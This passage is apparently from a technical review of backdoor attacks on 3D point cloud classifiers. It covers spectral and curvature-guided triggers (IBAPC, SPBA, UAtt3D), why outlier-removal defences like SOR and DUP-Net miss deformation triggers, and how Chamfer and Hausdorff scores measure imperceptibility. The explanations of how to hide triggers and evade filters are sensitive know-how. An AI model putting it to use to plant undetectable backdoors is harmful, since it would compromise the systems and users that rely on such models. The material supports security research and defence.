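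*iBA* acknowledges that this mixing can leave the points unevenly spread. The blend also can't properly represent two layers in the same direction, because its surface has only one height per direction. For example, a line from the centre of a table passes through both faces of the table top.

PointNet++ and DGCNN are so sensitive to the trigger that t = 0.4 is enough for an effective attack. At t = 0.2 the attack success rate is still considerable, but the triggered samples no longer form a separate cluster in DGCNN's features, so defences that look for such a cluster would presumably miss them.

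### Graph frequencies

IBAPC and SPBA also work with frequencies, but compute them from the points rather than from a sphere. *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (2022) explains how to treat a cloud as a graph by joining every point to its nearest neighbours. The coordinates are then a signal on the graph, much as brightness is a signal on a grid of pixels.

A frequency describes how quickly a signal changes between neighbours. Let A be the matrix with a 1 wherever two points are joined and D the diagonal matrix that counts each point's links. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and for any list of values v, one per point,

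$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{linked } i,j} (v_i - v_j)^2.$$

The sum is small if linked points have similar values and large if they differ. The eigenvectors of L are the basic patterns on the graph, and their eigenvalues rank them from smooth to rough.

Three points in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends, have these patterns:

| Eigenvalue | Pattern | Effect of adding 0.1 of it to the heights |
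|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | All three points rise by 0.058 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1)/√2 | One end rises by 0.071 and the other falls by 0.071 |
| 3 | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | The ends rise by 0.041 and the middle falls by 0.082 |

The first pattern of change is a shift, which normalisation removes. The second is a tilt, and the third is a kink. A cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024 such patterns, ranging from broad changes of outline to differences between adjacent points.

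The graph Fourier transform measures how much of each pattern a shape contains. If the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors and $X$ is the matrix of point coordinates, the coefficients are $U^\top X$, and multiplying them by $U$ restores the coordinates. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) changes these coefficients to fool a trained model at test time. A backdoor attack can instead use such a change as its trigger.

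The triggers' frequencies also help explain the PointNet results. *iBA* compares triggered and clean shapes by frequency band and finds that both IRBA and iBA affect a wide range, with IRBA strongest in the low bands and iBA in the middle ones. Weak iBA triggers and those from the diffusion autoencoder shift towards high frequencies, which, according to the paper, PointNet uses less. This is plausible, since PointNet processes each point separately until pooling and has little access to fine differences between neighbours.

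### IBAPC: a spectral trigger trained with the model

*Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed IBAPC, an attack from some of the researchers who had introduced NRBdoor two years earlier. The attacker transforms a point cloud into graph frequencies, changes the coefficients and transforms it back. Changing a single coefficient moves many points in a coordinated way, so the deformation affects both the global structure and the local points.

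The attacker learns the deformation during training rather than choosing it in advance. Training alternates between updating the victim's network and updating the trigger. It produces a backdoored network and the function that triggers it.

IBAPC requires far more access than poisoning a dataset, because the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. *STONE* notes that the attack falls outside the black-box setting for this reason. No one appears to have published a test of whether a spectral trigger learned on one network would still work if the attacker could only poison the training data for another.

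*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* replicates IBAPC with 10% poisoning and reports attack success rates of 91.6% to 96.6% across four networks on ModelNet40, and 95.4% to 98.5% on ShapeNetPart. Average clean accuracy was about one percentage point below that of clean models.

The algebra suggests that rotation augmentation should have little effect on such a trigger. Turning a cloud by a rotation A changes no distances, so every point keeps its neighbours and U stays the same. The new coefficients are

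$$U^\top (XA) = (U^\top X)A.$$

The rotation turns each row of coefficients without changing its length, so a rotated clean chair has the same strength at every frequency as before. If the trigger makes a chair unusually strong at some frequencies, rotating a clean chair will not reproduce that effect.

A fixed change to the coefficients can deform different objects in different ways, so it is less obvious what the deformed objects have in common. Each shape has its own graph and therefore its own patterns, and the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. In the three-point example, the last pattern could equally be (−1, 2, −1)/√6, and adding 0.1 of it would raise the middle point instead of lowering it. The network presumably learns to recognise an unusual amount of roughness at certain scales more than a particular bump.

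### SPBA: one small trigger for many patches

SPBA (Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack) applies the same idea to small patches. The attacker picks 32 well-spread anchor points and forms a patch from the 32 points nearest to each. The attacker uses a score to select 16 of these patches and adds the same change to the graph frequencies of each one. The trigger consists of 32 × 3 = 96 numbers, compared with 3,072 for IBAPC. Because the patches overlap, the trigger moves an average of 452 points, or 44% of the cloud, rather than 16 × 32 = 512.

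The score is meant to find places where people won't notice a change. Lou (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, had already searched for regions to which human vision is insensitive, in attacks on finished models. SPBA first estimates the curvature at a point x from its ten nearest neighbours q:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{q} \left|\left\langle \frac{q-x}{\lVert q-x\rVert},\, n_x \right\rangle\right|,$$

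where $n_x$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a flat table top, every neighbour lies at right angles to $n_x$ and C is zero. On a ball, C is above zero but nearly the same everywhere.

The score of a point is the standard deviation of C among its neighbours, and the score of a patch is the average score of its points. Flat boards and smooth balls therefore score close to zero, while edges, joints and small fittings score high. The attack concentrates on places where the curvature changes abruptly and avoids smooth surfaces, even curved ones.

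The attacker alternates between training the trigger and training the network, as in IBAPC. The trigger's loss rewards predictions of the target class and penalises movement, measured by point-by-point, Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. The penalty has to balance two kinds of distortion, since strong low-frequency changes bend the whole patch and strong high-frequency changes produce isolated outliers.

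With 10% poisoning, SPBA's attack success rate was 96.9% to 98.0% on ModelNet40 and 98.3% to 99.2% on ShapeNetPart. It was still 96.3% for PointNet++ on ModelNet40 with 2.5% poisoning.

Curvature guidance adds little to the attack success rate. The average on ModelNet40 was 97.6% with the highest-scoring patches, 96.4% with random ones and 95.5% with the lowest-scoring ones. The number of patches matters even less. A single patch of 32 points, about 3% of the cloud, gave 97.4% on PointNet++, against 98.0% with 16 patches. A network trained together with the trigger can therefore learn a very local deformation. The main reason to choose patches by curvature is to hide the change.

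Small patches also reduce the computation needed for the transform. Sixteen multiplications by a 32 × 32 matrix require 64 times less work than one by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which matches the published counts of 14.7 million operations for SPBA and 939.7 million for IBAPC on a batch of 64 clouds. These counts can't include finding the eigenvectors, which normally takes on the order of n³ operations, or about a billion for a single cloud of 1,024 points. Small patches should reduce the work of that step by an even larger factor. However, each training step updates both the network and the trigger, which takes two forward and backward passes.

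### UAtt3D: a new sample of the same surface

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* presents UAtt3D, which serves both as a backdoor trigger and as an attack on already trained models. The method is designed to make the cloud look better than the original, rather than to keep movements small. It estimates the underlying surface, places points on it by casting rays, spaces them evenly in all directions, and then fine-tunes the result. The attacker needs a substitute network, and the paper uses DGCNN.

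Ordinary point clouds are random samples, so they have clumps and gaps. One of the paper's measures of evenness is the variance in the number of neighbours each point has within a fixed radius. The variance is 25 if half the points have 10 neighbours and half have 20, but zero if every point has 15, even though the two clouds may have the same shape and average density.

UAtt3D is at the limit of what counts as deformation. It leaves the surface largely in place, as turning a round bowl about its own axis would, but the points are no longer randomly placed, and a network can learn that pattern. Lou calls such changes "non-shape-altering point movements". ABA, an attack described in *STONE*, is also close to this limit because it moves points within the surface's tangent plane. iBA's folded grid changes both the object's shape and the texture of the sampling.

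UAtt3D's attack success rate was 92.1% for DGCNN on ModelNet40 with 5% poisoning. It stayed between 91.8% and 92.8% under rotation, jitter, scaling or shifting alone, and was 92.4% with all four combined. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve the even spacing of points. Jitter should disturb it by an amount that depends on the size of the noise, which the supplement does not give.

The paper also reports tests with four ways of resampling the triggered clouds, and DGCNN's ASR stayed above 93% with all of them. PointNet++'s ASR was above 98% with three of the methods but 66.2% with midpoint interpolation, which inserts new points between existing ones. The paper concludes that the trigger doesn't strictly depend on even spacing. That may be right, especially as the fine-tuning can introduce other changes, but the other three methods mostly thin out the existing points. Drawing a new random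 sample from the surface would be a harder test.

### Augmentation under equal settings

Two papers compared learned triggers with IRBA, applying one augmentation at a time. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* used PointNet++ on ModelNet40 and poisoned 10% of the data. *iBA* used DGCNN on ModelNet10 and poisoned 2%. All values are ASRs in per cent.

| Augmentation | 10% poisoned: IRBA | IBAPC | SPBA | 2% poisoned: IRBA | iBA |
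|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 81.6 | 99.5 |
| Vertical rotation, about 10° | 97.7 | 95.9 | 98.2 | 78.7 | 100 |
| Three-axis rotation, about 10° | 92.8 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 53.8 | 100 |
| Scaling | 99.5 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 80.4 | 99.8 |
| Shifting | 97.9 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 77.8 | 100 |
| Dropping points | 94.9 | 94.9 | 97.2 | 85.9 | 99.3 |
| Jitter | 90.0 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 99.6 |

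At 10% poisoning, the learned triggers, IBAPC and SPBA, lose slightly less ASR under augmentation than IRBA. The largest drop is 8.2 points for IRBA, 3.9 for IBAPC and 3.0 for SPBA. However, IBAPC has a lower ASR before augmentation, so its average over the six augmentations is 94.9%, slightly below IRBA's 95.5%.

The comparison also favours IBAPC and SPBA if the augmentation was applied while their triggers were being optimised, because the triggers could then adapt to it, whereas IRBA's settings stayed fixed. Clean accuracy changes from one augmentation to the next, which implies that the models were retrained each time, and training in these two attacks includes optimising the trigger.

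The iBA test is fairer in the access it gives attackers, because neither controls training. The learned trigger clearly does better, but the low poisoning rate puts IRBA at a disadvantage. In Gao and colleagues' tests, IRBA's ASR kept rising until they poisoned about 8% of the data. Three-axis rotation lowered its ASR by 28 points at 2% poisoning and by 5.5 points at 10%. The networks and datasets also differ, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole gap, but the low rate makes the 53.8% result a poor guide to how the warp behaves when the attacker can poison more data. The increase from 81.6% to 85.9% when points were dropped also suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

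The evidence therefore favours learned triggers under mild augmentation, most clearly for three-axis rotation. Gao and colleagues reduced IRBA's ASR to 47.5% by using full-circle rotation about all three axes and applying the augmentation steps together. None of the tests in the table did either. UAtt3D's combined test came closer, but it compared UAtt3D only with the orientation trigger.

### Rebuilding the training data

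A defender can also use an autoencoder to transform the training data. *iBA* considers a victim who suspects an attack and does this to the whole ModelNet10 training set, without changing the labels, before training on it. The table shows how this affected the iBA backdoor.

| Transformation the victim applies | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRBA's warp | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Diffusion autoencoder | 93.4 | 21.6 |
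| Folding autoencoder trained with the Chamfer distance only | 71.1 | 5.6 |
| The attacker's trigger at half strength (t = 0.5) | 88.9 | 18.0 |
| The attacker's trigger at full strength | 76.3 | 2.1 |

A second reconstruction weakens the backdoor by damaging the trigger in the poisoned samples and, if the victim's autoencoder resembles the attacker's, by adding something like the trigger to thousands of correctly labelled shapes. Rotation augmentation works through the second effect. The folding autoencoders remove the backdoor most thoroughly but reduce accuracy too much to be practical.

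The diffusion autoencoder lowered the ASR to 6.5% for IRBA and 2.8% for the orientation trigger, with clean accuracy above 93% in each case. For IRBA, this is a much better result than any augmentation has achieved. The autoencoder was less effective against the ball trigger, where the ASR was 57.8%. The victim does not need to know which of these triggers the attacker used.

The main obstacle to this defence is that its autoencoder was trained on clean data, which a victim with a poisoned dataset may not have. *iBA* suggests that an autoencoder trained on the poisoned dataset might still reconstruct the rare triggered shapes poorly, but does not test this. An attacker who expected the defence could also try to train a trigger that survives it.

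Another option is to detect the altered samples. Given the exact trigger and ten clean and ten triggered examples, a simple classifier using standard descriptions of local surface geometry reached an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Without any knowledge of the trigger, the best anomaly detector was tested on about 900 shapes, 45 of them triggered. When it flagged a fifth of the data, it caught about 41 of the triggered shapes (91%) but also flagged some 140 clean ones.

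## Why outlier removal misses triggers that add no points

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. It is much simpler than rebuilding the training data with an autoencoder, and it needs no clean samples. SOR can remove a ball of added points, but a rotation, stretch or smooth warp moves neighbouring points together, so there are no stray points to delete.

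### Two versions of the filter

SOR began as a way to clean up scanner noise. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, used it against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. For each point $x_i$, the filter computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert.$$

It then takes the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation σ of these n values and keeps the points with

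$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\sigma.$$

A smaller α makes the filter stricter. The number of deleted points varies from cloud to cloud.

Gao and colleagues measure each point's distance to its 30 nearest neighbours and always delete the 100 points with the largest distances. This removes about a tenth of a 1,024-point cloud, whether or not it contains any outliers.

### A five-point example

This example uses five points in a plane: A (0, 0), B (3, 0), C (3, 4), D (0, 4) and E (6, 4). With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of A are B and D, at distances 3 and 4, so its average distance is 3.5. The table gives each point's average after various changes, with the threshold for α = 1.

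| Change | A | B | C | D | E | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.82 |
| Rotation by any angle | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.82 |
| Enlargement by 10% | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.3 | 3.85 | 4.4 | 4.20 |
| Stretch by 20% along x | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.49 | 4.20 |
| E alone moved to (12, 4) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.42 | 7.05 |

Point E exceeds the threshold even in the unchanged shape because it sits at the tip. A strict filter also removes such points from clean objects.

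A rotation preserves every distance, so the filter deletes exactly the same points as before. Filtering a rotated cloud therefore gives the same result as rotating the filtered cloud:

$$\mathrm{SOR}(XA) = \mathrm{SOR}(X)\,A.$$

Outlier removal deletes a few points from the poisoned sample but leaves it rotated by the full 10°. Uniform enlargement multiplies the removal threshold and every point's average distance to its nearest neighbors by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the points rank either.

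A stretch or shear can change the ranking, but only within limits. If a matrix multiplies every length by a factor between m and M, each $d_i$ also changes by a factor between m and M. This holds even if some points acquire new nearest neighbours, because the old neighbours are now at an average distance of at most $M d_i$ and the new ones can't be further away on average. Applying the same argument to the inverse matrix gives the lower limit. For the noisy-rotation matrix K, m is 0.83 and M is 1.16. No such limit applies when a single point moves on its own, as in the last row of the table.

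A smooth warp changes the spacing between points by a factor that varies across the object but is nearly the same for close neighbours. In the one-dimensional example of the weighted local transformation, with a scaling factor of 5 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the spacing after normalisation shrinks to about half in the middle of the segment and grows by a factor of 1.7 at the ends. SOR might trim a few extra points at the ends, but the remaining points would still be in their warped positions.

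### Results with SOR alone

Gao and colleagues tested SOR without any augmentation, using PointNet++ on ModelNet10.

| Trigger | ASR without SOR (%) | ASR with SOR (%) | Clean accuracy without SOR (%) | Clean accuracy with SOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 100 | 17.2 | 93.2 | 84.4 |
| Orientation | 98.3 | 98.6 | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| IRBA's warp | 98.1 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 |

The results match what the geometry predicts. SOR lowers clean accuracy by 8.8 percentage points with the ball trigger but by at most one with the other two, so the filter itself does little harm. The larger loss probably comes from label noise, as it does when rotation augmentation hides the orientation trigger. A victim who trains with and without SOR and sees a drop of this size has some reason to suspect poisoning.

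In published tests, SOR has little effect on learned deformations, as with IRBA. With DGCNN on ModelNet10, *iBA* reports that SOR lowered the ASR of its own trigger only from 99.5% to 98.9%. The orientation trigger went from 86.0% to 86.3%, and IRBA stayed at 81.6%. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* varied k from 2 to 65 and found only slight changes for UAtt3D, on both DGCNN and PointNet++. UAtt3D spaces the points evenly, which leaves fewer outliers than in a clean cloud.

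Fan and colleagues did not test their noisy-rotation trigger, NRBdoor, against SOR, but the limits on neighbour distances suggest that it would survive. Triggers that alter graph frequencies have no such guarantee, because a high-frequency change can push neighbouring points in opposite directions. The designer has to keep that change small, which is one purpose of the Hausdorff penalty in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*.

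### Random sampling and DUP-Net

Random sampling deletes points regardless of position. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that keeps each point with probability one half. When Gao and colleagues applied random sampling during training, the ASR was 100% for the ball, 97.3% for the orientation trigger and 96.7% for IRBA.

A rotated chair still looks rotated after losing half its points. The ball survives because at least one of its points is likely to remain. It has about ten points in these experiments, and if each has a one-half chance of being kept, the chance of losing all ten is one in 1,024.

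DUP-Net applies SOR, then uses a neural network to fill in new points along the underlying surface. Zhou and colleagues reason that adversarial points tend to lie off the surfaces of natural objects, so deleting them and refilling the cloud should restore the shape. Their results with PointNet fit this reasoning, as the defence stopped 83.8% of one attack that shifts points, but only 9.0% of an attack that deletes 200 points and leaves the rest on the surface.

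A rotated or warped object still has a complete surface, and DUP-Net fills in that surface. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate under DUP-Net was 98.7% for the orientation trigger and 98.3% for IRBA, but it fell to 14.4% for the ball trigger. *iBA* reports success rates of 85.2% for the orientation trigger, 91.1% for IRBA and 89.7% for its own trigger.

The same paper also tested a low-pass filter, which discards the high-order spherical harmonics that describe a shape's finest detail. With the filter, the ASR was 80.4% for the orientation trigger, 77.1% for IRBA and 88.3% for iBA. Rotating a shape mixes components only within each order, so discarding the high orders can't remove a rotation. The 11-point fall for iBA suggests that a small part of its trigger lies in the high orders.

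### Why results for the ball trigger disagree

*STONE* describes SOR as particularly effective against inserted points, because these points disturb the cloud's density. Li and colleagues, however, found that SOR with DUP-Net's settings hardly affected their ball trigger, and that the ASR dropped by about 8% only when k reached 20. The two experiments used different balls and filters.

| Study | Points in the ball | Ball radius and space | Filter | Effect on the ball's ASR |
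|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 51 | 0.05, cube of side 1 | DUP-Net's settings, then larger k | Almost none, then about 8% lower at k = 20 |
| Gao and colleagues | About 10 | 0.05, ball of radius 1 | 30 neighbours, 100 points deleted | From 100% to 17.2% |
| *iBA* | About 20 | 0.1, cube of side 2 | Count of points within 0.1 | From 100% to 0.0% |
| *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* | Not stated | 0.05, cube of side 1 | Threshold with α = 1, k from 2 to 65 | Down to 50.5% at k = 65 (DGCNN) |

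The most likely explanation is that the ball has more points than k, the number of nearest neighbours SOR uses for each point. If the ball has 51 points spread over its surface and k is 20, all 20 nearest neighbours of a ball point are also in the ball, at an average distance of about 0.04. On a spherical object that fills the cube, the average is about 0.09. Because the ball is more tightly packed than the object, SOR gives its points the lowest outlier scores in the cloud.

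If k is at least as large as the number of ball points b, each ball point has only b − 1 neighbours in the ball, and the rest must come from the object. Let s be the typical distance within the ball and D the distance to the object. The average is then roughly

$$d \approx \frac{(b-1)\,s + (k-b+1)\,D}{k}.$$

In Gao and colleagues' setup, the ball has about 10 points (b) and the filter uses 30 neighbours (k), so 21 of each ball point's neighbours lie on the object. With s = 0.07 and D = 0.5, the mean distance d from a ball point to its neighbours is 0.37, compared with 0.23 for points on a sphere that fills the space. The filter would therefore include the ten ball points among the 100 it deletes.

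D is uncertain here because Gao and colleagues give the same centre for the ball as Li and colleagues, (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), but scale the objects differently. That position is in a corner of Li and colleagues' cube but close to the middle of a unit ball centred on the origin.

The drop to 50.5% at k = 65 supports this explanation. If that ball also had 51 points, 15 of the 65 neighbours would lie on the object, and d would be about 0.05 + 0.23D. For points on a sphere that fills the cube, d would average 0.17. The ball would stand out only when D was well above 0.5, so the filter would catch it on some objects but not others.

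The rule in *iBA* deletes any point with fewer than 50 others within a distance of 0.1. A ball of 20 points has too few to survive this on its own. But the rule as printed would also delete nearly all of the object, because when 1,024 points are spread over a sphere that fills the cube, each has only two or three others within 0.1. Clean accuracy was still 92.6%, so the experiment must have used other settings or a different scale.

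The size of the ball may also explain the conflicting DUP-Net results for this trigger, 14.4% in Gao and colleagues' test and 100% in *iBA*. DUP-Net starts with SOR, which would have removed Gao and colleagues' ten-point ball if they kept k at 30. A smaller k could miss a ball of 20 points. The two tests also used different networks.

A defender can therefore catch larger balls by raising k or by setting a lower limit on $d_i$ as well as an upper one. Zhou and colleagues describe trimming on both sides of the mean, but their formula and algorithm use only the upper limit. Neither change would help against a rotation, because rotating the cloud leaves $d_i$ the same for every k.

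### Deleting the points that matter most to the network

Fan and colleagues tried a defence that selects points by their influence on the network instead of their spacing. For a point at distance $r_i$ from the centre of the cloud, the score is

$$s_i = -\frac{dL}{dr_i}\, r_i^{1+\beta},$$

where L is the loss and β is a constant that they set to 1. A high score means that moving the point towards the centre would increase the loss sharply. The defence deletes the 35 points with the highest scores.

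They tested outlier removal with PointNet on ModelNet40 against the attack of Xiang and colleagues, which inserts a cluster of 32 points. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 82% to 23% according to the paper's introduction and conclusion, and from 89.4% to 25.4% according to its results section, a drop of about 60 percentage points in either case. For NRBdoor, the ASR fell only from 93.4% to 88.4%, because deleting 3% of the points in a sheared chair leaves the remaining points sheared.

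The test favours the defence in one respect, because its limit of 35 points is very close to the size of the cluster, which a real defender would not know. *iBA* makes a similar choice by marking the top 2% of points, exactly the ball's share of the cloud. The marked points clearly reveal the ball, but iBA's own trigger is not concentrated in this way.

Fan and colleagues also give no clean accuracy for the defended model. This omission matters because attackers have used the same kind of score to choose which points to delete. Zhou and colleagues describe how these attacks make a classifier fail by removing the points most important to its predictions.

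### What a filter would have to measure

Rotation preserves all distances and angles between the points in a cloud, so a filter cannot detect it from the cloud alone. To detect that a chair has been rotated, the filter must compare its pose with the usual pose of chairs.

A stretch or shear changes the object's internal geometry, but over distances much longer than those between neighbouring points. To detect it, the filter would have to check proportions, or whether corners that should be square still are. For the weighted local transformation, the ratio of thickness to length in boards and legs might be a useful measure, if thickening is what the warps have in common. Each of these measures requires some knowledge of what is normal for the class.

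UAtt3D might be easier to detect because its point spacing is too regular. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that, on the real scans in ScanObjectNN, one measure of unevenness was 365 for clean clouds and 157 for triggered ones. SOR already computes the spread of neighbour distances, σ, but uses it only to set the threshold within each cloud. Comparing σ between clouds could flag unusually regular samples, although there appears to be no published test of this.

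The trigger is not confined to a few removable points, so all these measures would flag whole samples for the defender to discard or relabel.

Other defences measure how the trained model responds. Ning and colleagues describe two of them. STRIP overlays clean clouds on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, while Spectral Signature looks for unusual features inside the network. UAtt3D still had an attack success rate of 87.2% after Spectral Signature had filtered the training data.

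PointCRT, which checks whether predictions stay the same when the cloud is corrupted, did better in a test reported in *iBA*, where the defender knew how the attacker made the trigger. Guessing would score 50%, and PointCRT scored 99.7% for the ball, 96.0% for IRBA, 87.7% for iBA and 76.0% for the orientation trigger. That last trigger, a plain rotation, was the hardest to detect, but it is also the easiest to remove with rotation augmentation.

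## How imperceptibility to people is measured

Papers on geometric triggers generally claim that people would not notice the change. They usually support this claim with a score for the distance between triggered clouds and the originals, but scores for the same trigger differ by a factor of about four between papers. *iBA* relies on such scores alone. Gao and colleagues, *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, and *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also report showing triggered clouds to people, but none of the three studies measured how often people can tell a triggered cloud from a clean one.

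### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Because points are unordered, a distance between two clouds X and Y needs a rule for which points to compare. Chamfer distance compares each point with the nearest point of the other cloud, averages the results, and adds the averages for the two directions:

$$\mathrm{CD}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}\lVert x-y\rVert+\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}\lVert y-x\rVert.$$

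Hausdorff distance keeps only the largest of the nearest-point distances:

$$\mathrm{HD}(X,Y)=\max\Big\{\max_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y}\lVert x-y\rVert,\ \max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X}\lVert y-x\rVert\Big\}.$$

Neither formula tracks where a given point went. For example, if 36 points are spaced 10° apart round a circle of radius 1, rotating them by 10° about its centre moves each point by 0.17, exactly to where its neighbour was. Both distances are therefore zero.

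| Turn of the ring | Distance each point moves | Hausdorff distance | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 5° | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.174 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |
| 95° | 1.475 | 0.087 | 0.174 |

With 360 points instead of 36, no turn at all could raise the Hausdorff distance above 0.009.

For a ring, the low score matches what a viewer would see, but the score is more misleading for a square table top. If the attacker turns the table by 10° about the vertical axis, most points on the top slide along the original surface and land close to other original points. Only points near the edges leave the surface, so the score stays low even though a viewer can see that the edges have turned.

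### Squaring and normalisation

Many programs that compute Chamfer distance square each nearest-point distance before averaging. Gao and colleagues and *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* report Chamfer scores without giving the formula, so readers have to work out which version they used. Squaring gives more weight to a few distant points, which can reverse the ranking of two triggers. The next table compares two changes, with scores multiplied by 100.

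| Change to the cloud | Plain Chamfer distance | Squared version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the points lie 0.5 away from the object | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The whole surface moves outwards by 0.03 | 6.0 | 0.18 |

A ball of added points resembles the first change, and a smooth warp resembles the second. The plain version rates the warp as twelve times worse than the ball, but the squared version rates the ball as worse.

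The score also depends on the size of the normalised objects. Distances in a cloud that fills a cube of side 2 are twice as large as in the same cloud scaled to a cube of side 1, and squared distances are four times as large. The score can also depend on whether the researcher computes it before or after normalisation. Enlarging a sphere of radius 1 by 10% gives a squared score of 2.0 (again times 100) before normalisation and zero afterwards, although the classifier receives the same cloud in both cases.

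Two random samples of points from the same unchanged object have a nonzero score. For samples of 1,024 points from a sphere of radius 1, the squared score is about 0.78. Objects with less surface area score lower. Published scores for deformations are often below this level because researchers compare a cloud with a transformed copy of the same points. A difference smaller than ordinary sampling noise is weak evidence of what a viewer would see.

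### Four sets of scores for the same triggers

The table gives Chamfer scores on ModelNet40, all converted to the same multiple of 100.

| Source | Ball | Rotation | IRBA | IRBA divided by rotation | Ball divided by IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| *iBA* | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1.85 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
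| *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* | 0.49 | Not given | 2.09 | – | 0.2 |

Gao and colleagues' ball trigger scores more than twice as high as their warp, but in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* the warp scores more than four times as high as the ball. The two papers' results therefore support opposite conclusions about which trigger is better hidden.

The order of warping and normalising doesn't explain this. *iBA* states that it normalised the cloud after IRBA's warp, and the other groups must have done the same, because otherwise a warped sphere would score 50 or more even in the smallest space these papers used.

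The scale of the clouds may explain part of the disagreement, but not the reversal, because a factor common to all triggers can't change their order. IRBA scores 3.5 to 4 times as high as the rotation in all three papers that report both. For these two triggers, the scores in the table's third row are about four times those in the second, and the same factor separates the two papers on ShapeNetPart. Doubling the size of every cloud would produce this factor if both papers squared the distances. Scale also doesn't explain the high score in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, which fitted its objects into a cube half as wide as the one in *iBA* and so should have got lower scores.

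Squaring the distances could produce the reversal, and *iBA* squared them, judging by its published figures. Its ball has 2% of the points, about 20 out of 1,024, and a Hausdorff distance of 0.47. If all 20 points lie about that far from the object, the squared score is 20/1,024 × 0.47² × 100, or 0.43, close to the published 0.41. Without squaring, the score would be 0.92. Gao and colleagues report the same score for the rotation, which suggests they squared the distances too.

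The distances in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* are harder to interpret. It reports a Hausdorff distance of 0.0867 and a Chamfer distance of 0.0209 for IRBA, before multiplying by 100. If only the Chamfer distance were squared, it couldn't exceed twice the square of the Hausdorff distance, or 0.0150. This limit is only approximate because the reported distances are averages over many objects. The Chamfer distance is above it, so probably either both distances are squared or neither is.

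The Chamfer distance of UAtt3D, the paper's own trigger, suggests that the paper squares its distances. UAtt3D places new points on the object's surface and scores 0.0040. For a sphere in a cube of side 1, the nearest-point distances between the original points and a new random sample are about 0.028. Summed in both directions, they give a Chamfer distance of 0.056 without squaring and 0.002 with it, and the squared figure is much closer to UAtt3D's score. If the Hausdorff distances are also squared, the unsquared distance for IRBA is about 0.29.

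The ball most likely caused the reversal, because each paper used a different one. Its squared score is roughly its share of the points times the square of its distance from the object. The stated shares range from 1% in Gao and colleagues' tests to 3% in the SPBA experiments, and the papers placed the ball at three different sets of coordinates.

Gao and colleagues' score for the ball is higher than their stated settings allow. They place the ball near the centre of a space of radius 1, so its points can be at most about 1 away from the object. With 1% of the points, the score is then at most about 1.0 and should be far lower for most objects, but they report 1.14. The ball may have been further out than they state, or they may have normalised the cloud again after adding it, which would move every point and raise the score.

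Gao and colleagues' Chamfer distance for IRBA on ShapeNetPart also looks odd. At 0.12, it is a quarter of their ModelNet40 figure and slightly below the 0.14 they report for the rotation. *iBA* also reports 0.14 for the rotation, but it reports 0.41 for IRBA, not far from its own ModelNet40 result. Gao and colleagues' claim that IRBA has the lowest Chamfer distance on ShapeNetPart therefore depends on a figure that the replication did not reproduce.

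### Scores for the learned triggers

*iBA* adds the Wasserstein distance, which matches the points of the two clouds one to one so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. According to the paper, it suits clouds that may differ in density, while Chamfer distance is sensitive to outliers but not to small movements. These are the paper's results on ModelNet40, with each column in its original units.

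| Trigger | Chamfer | Wasserstein | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.41 | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| Rotation | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| IRBA | 0.47 | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| iBA | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

The ball is slightly better hidden than IRBA by the first two measures but more than three times worse by the third. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* shows a similar conflict for the noisy-rotation trigger, NRBdoor, which has a higher Chamfer score than the ball (0.85 against 0.49) but a lower Hausdorff score (4.47 against 11.16). None of the three human studies included NRBdoor, so it is unclear which measure is closer to what people see.

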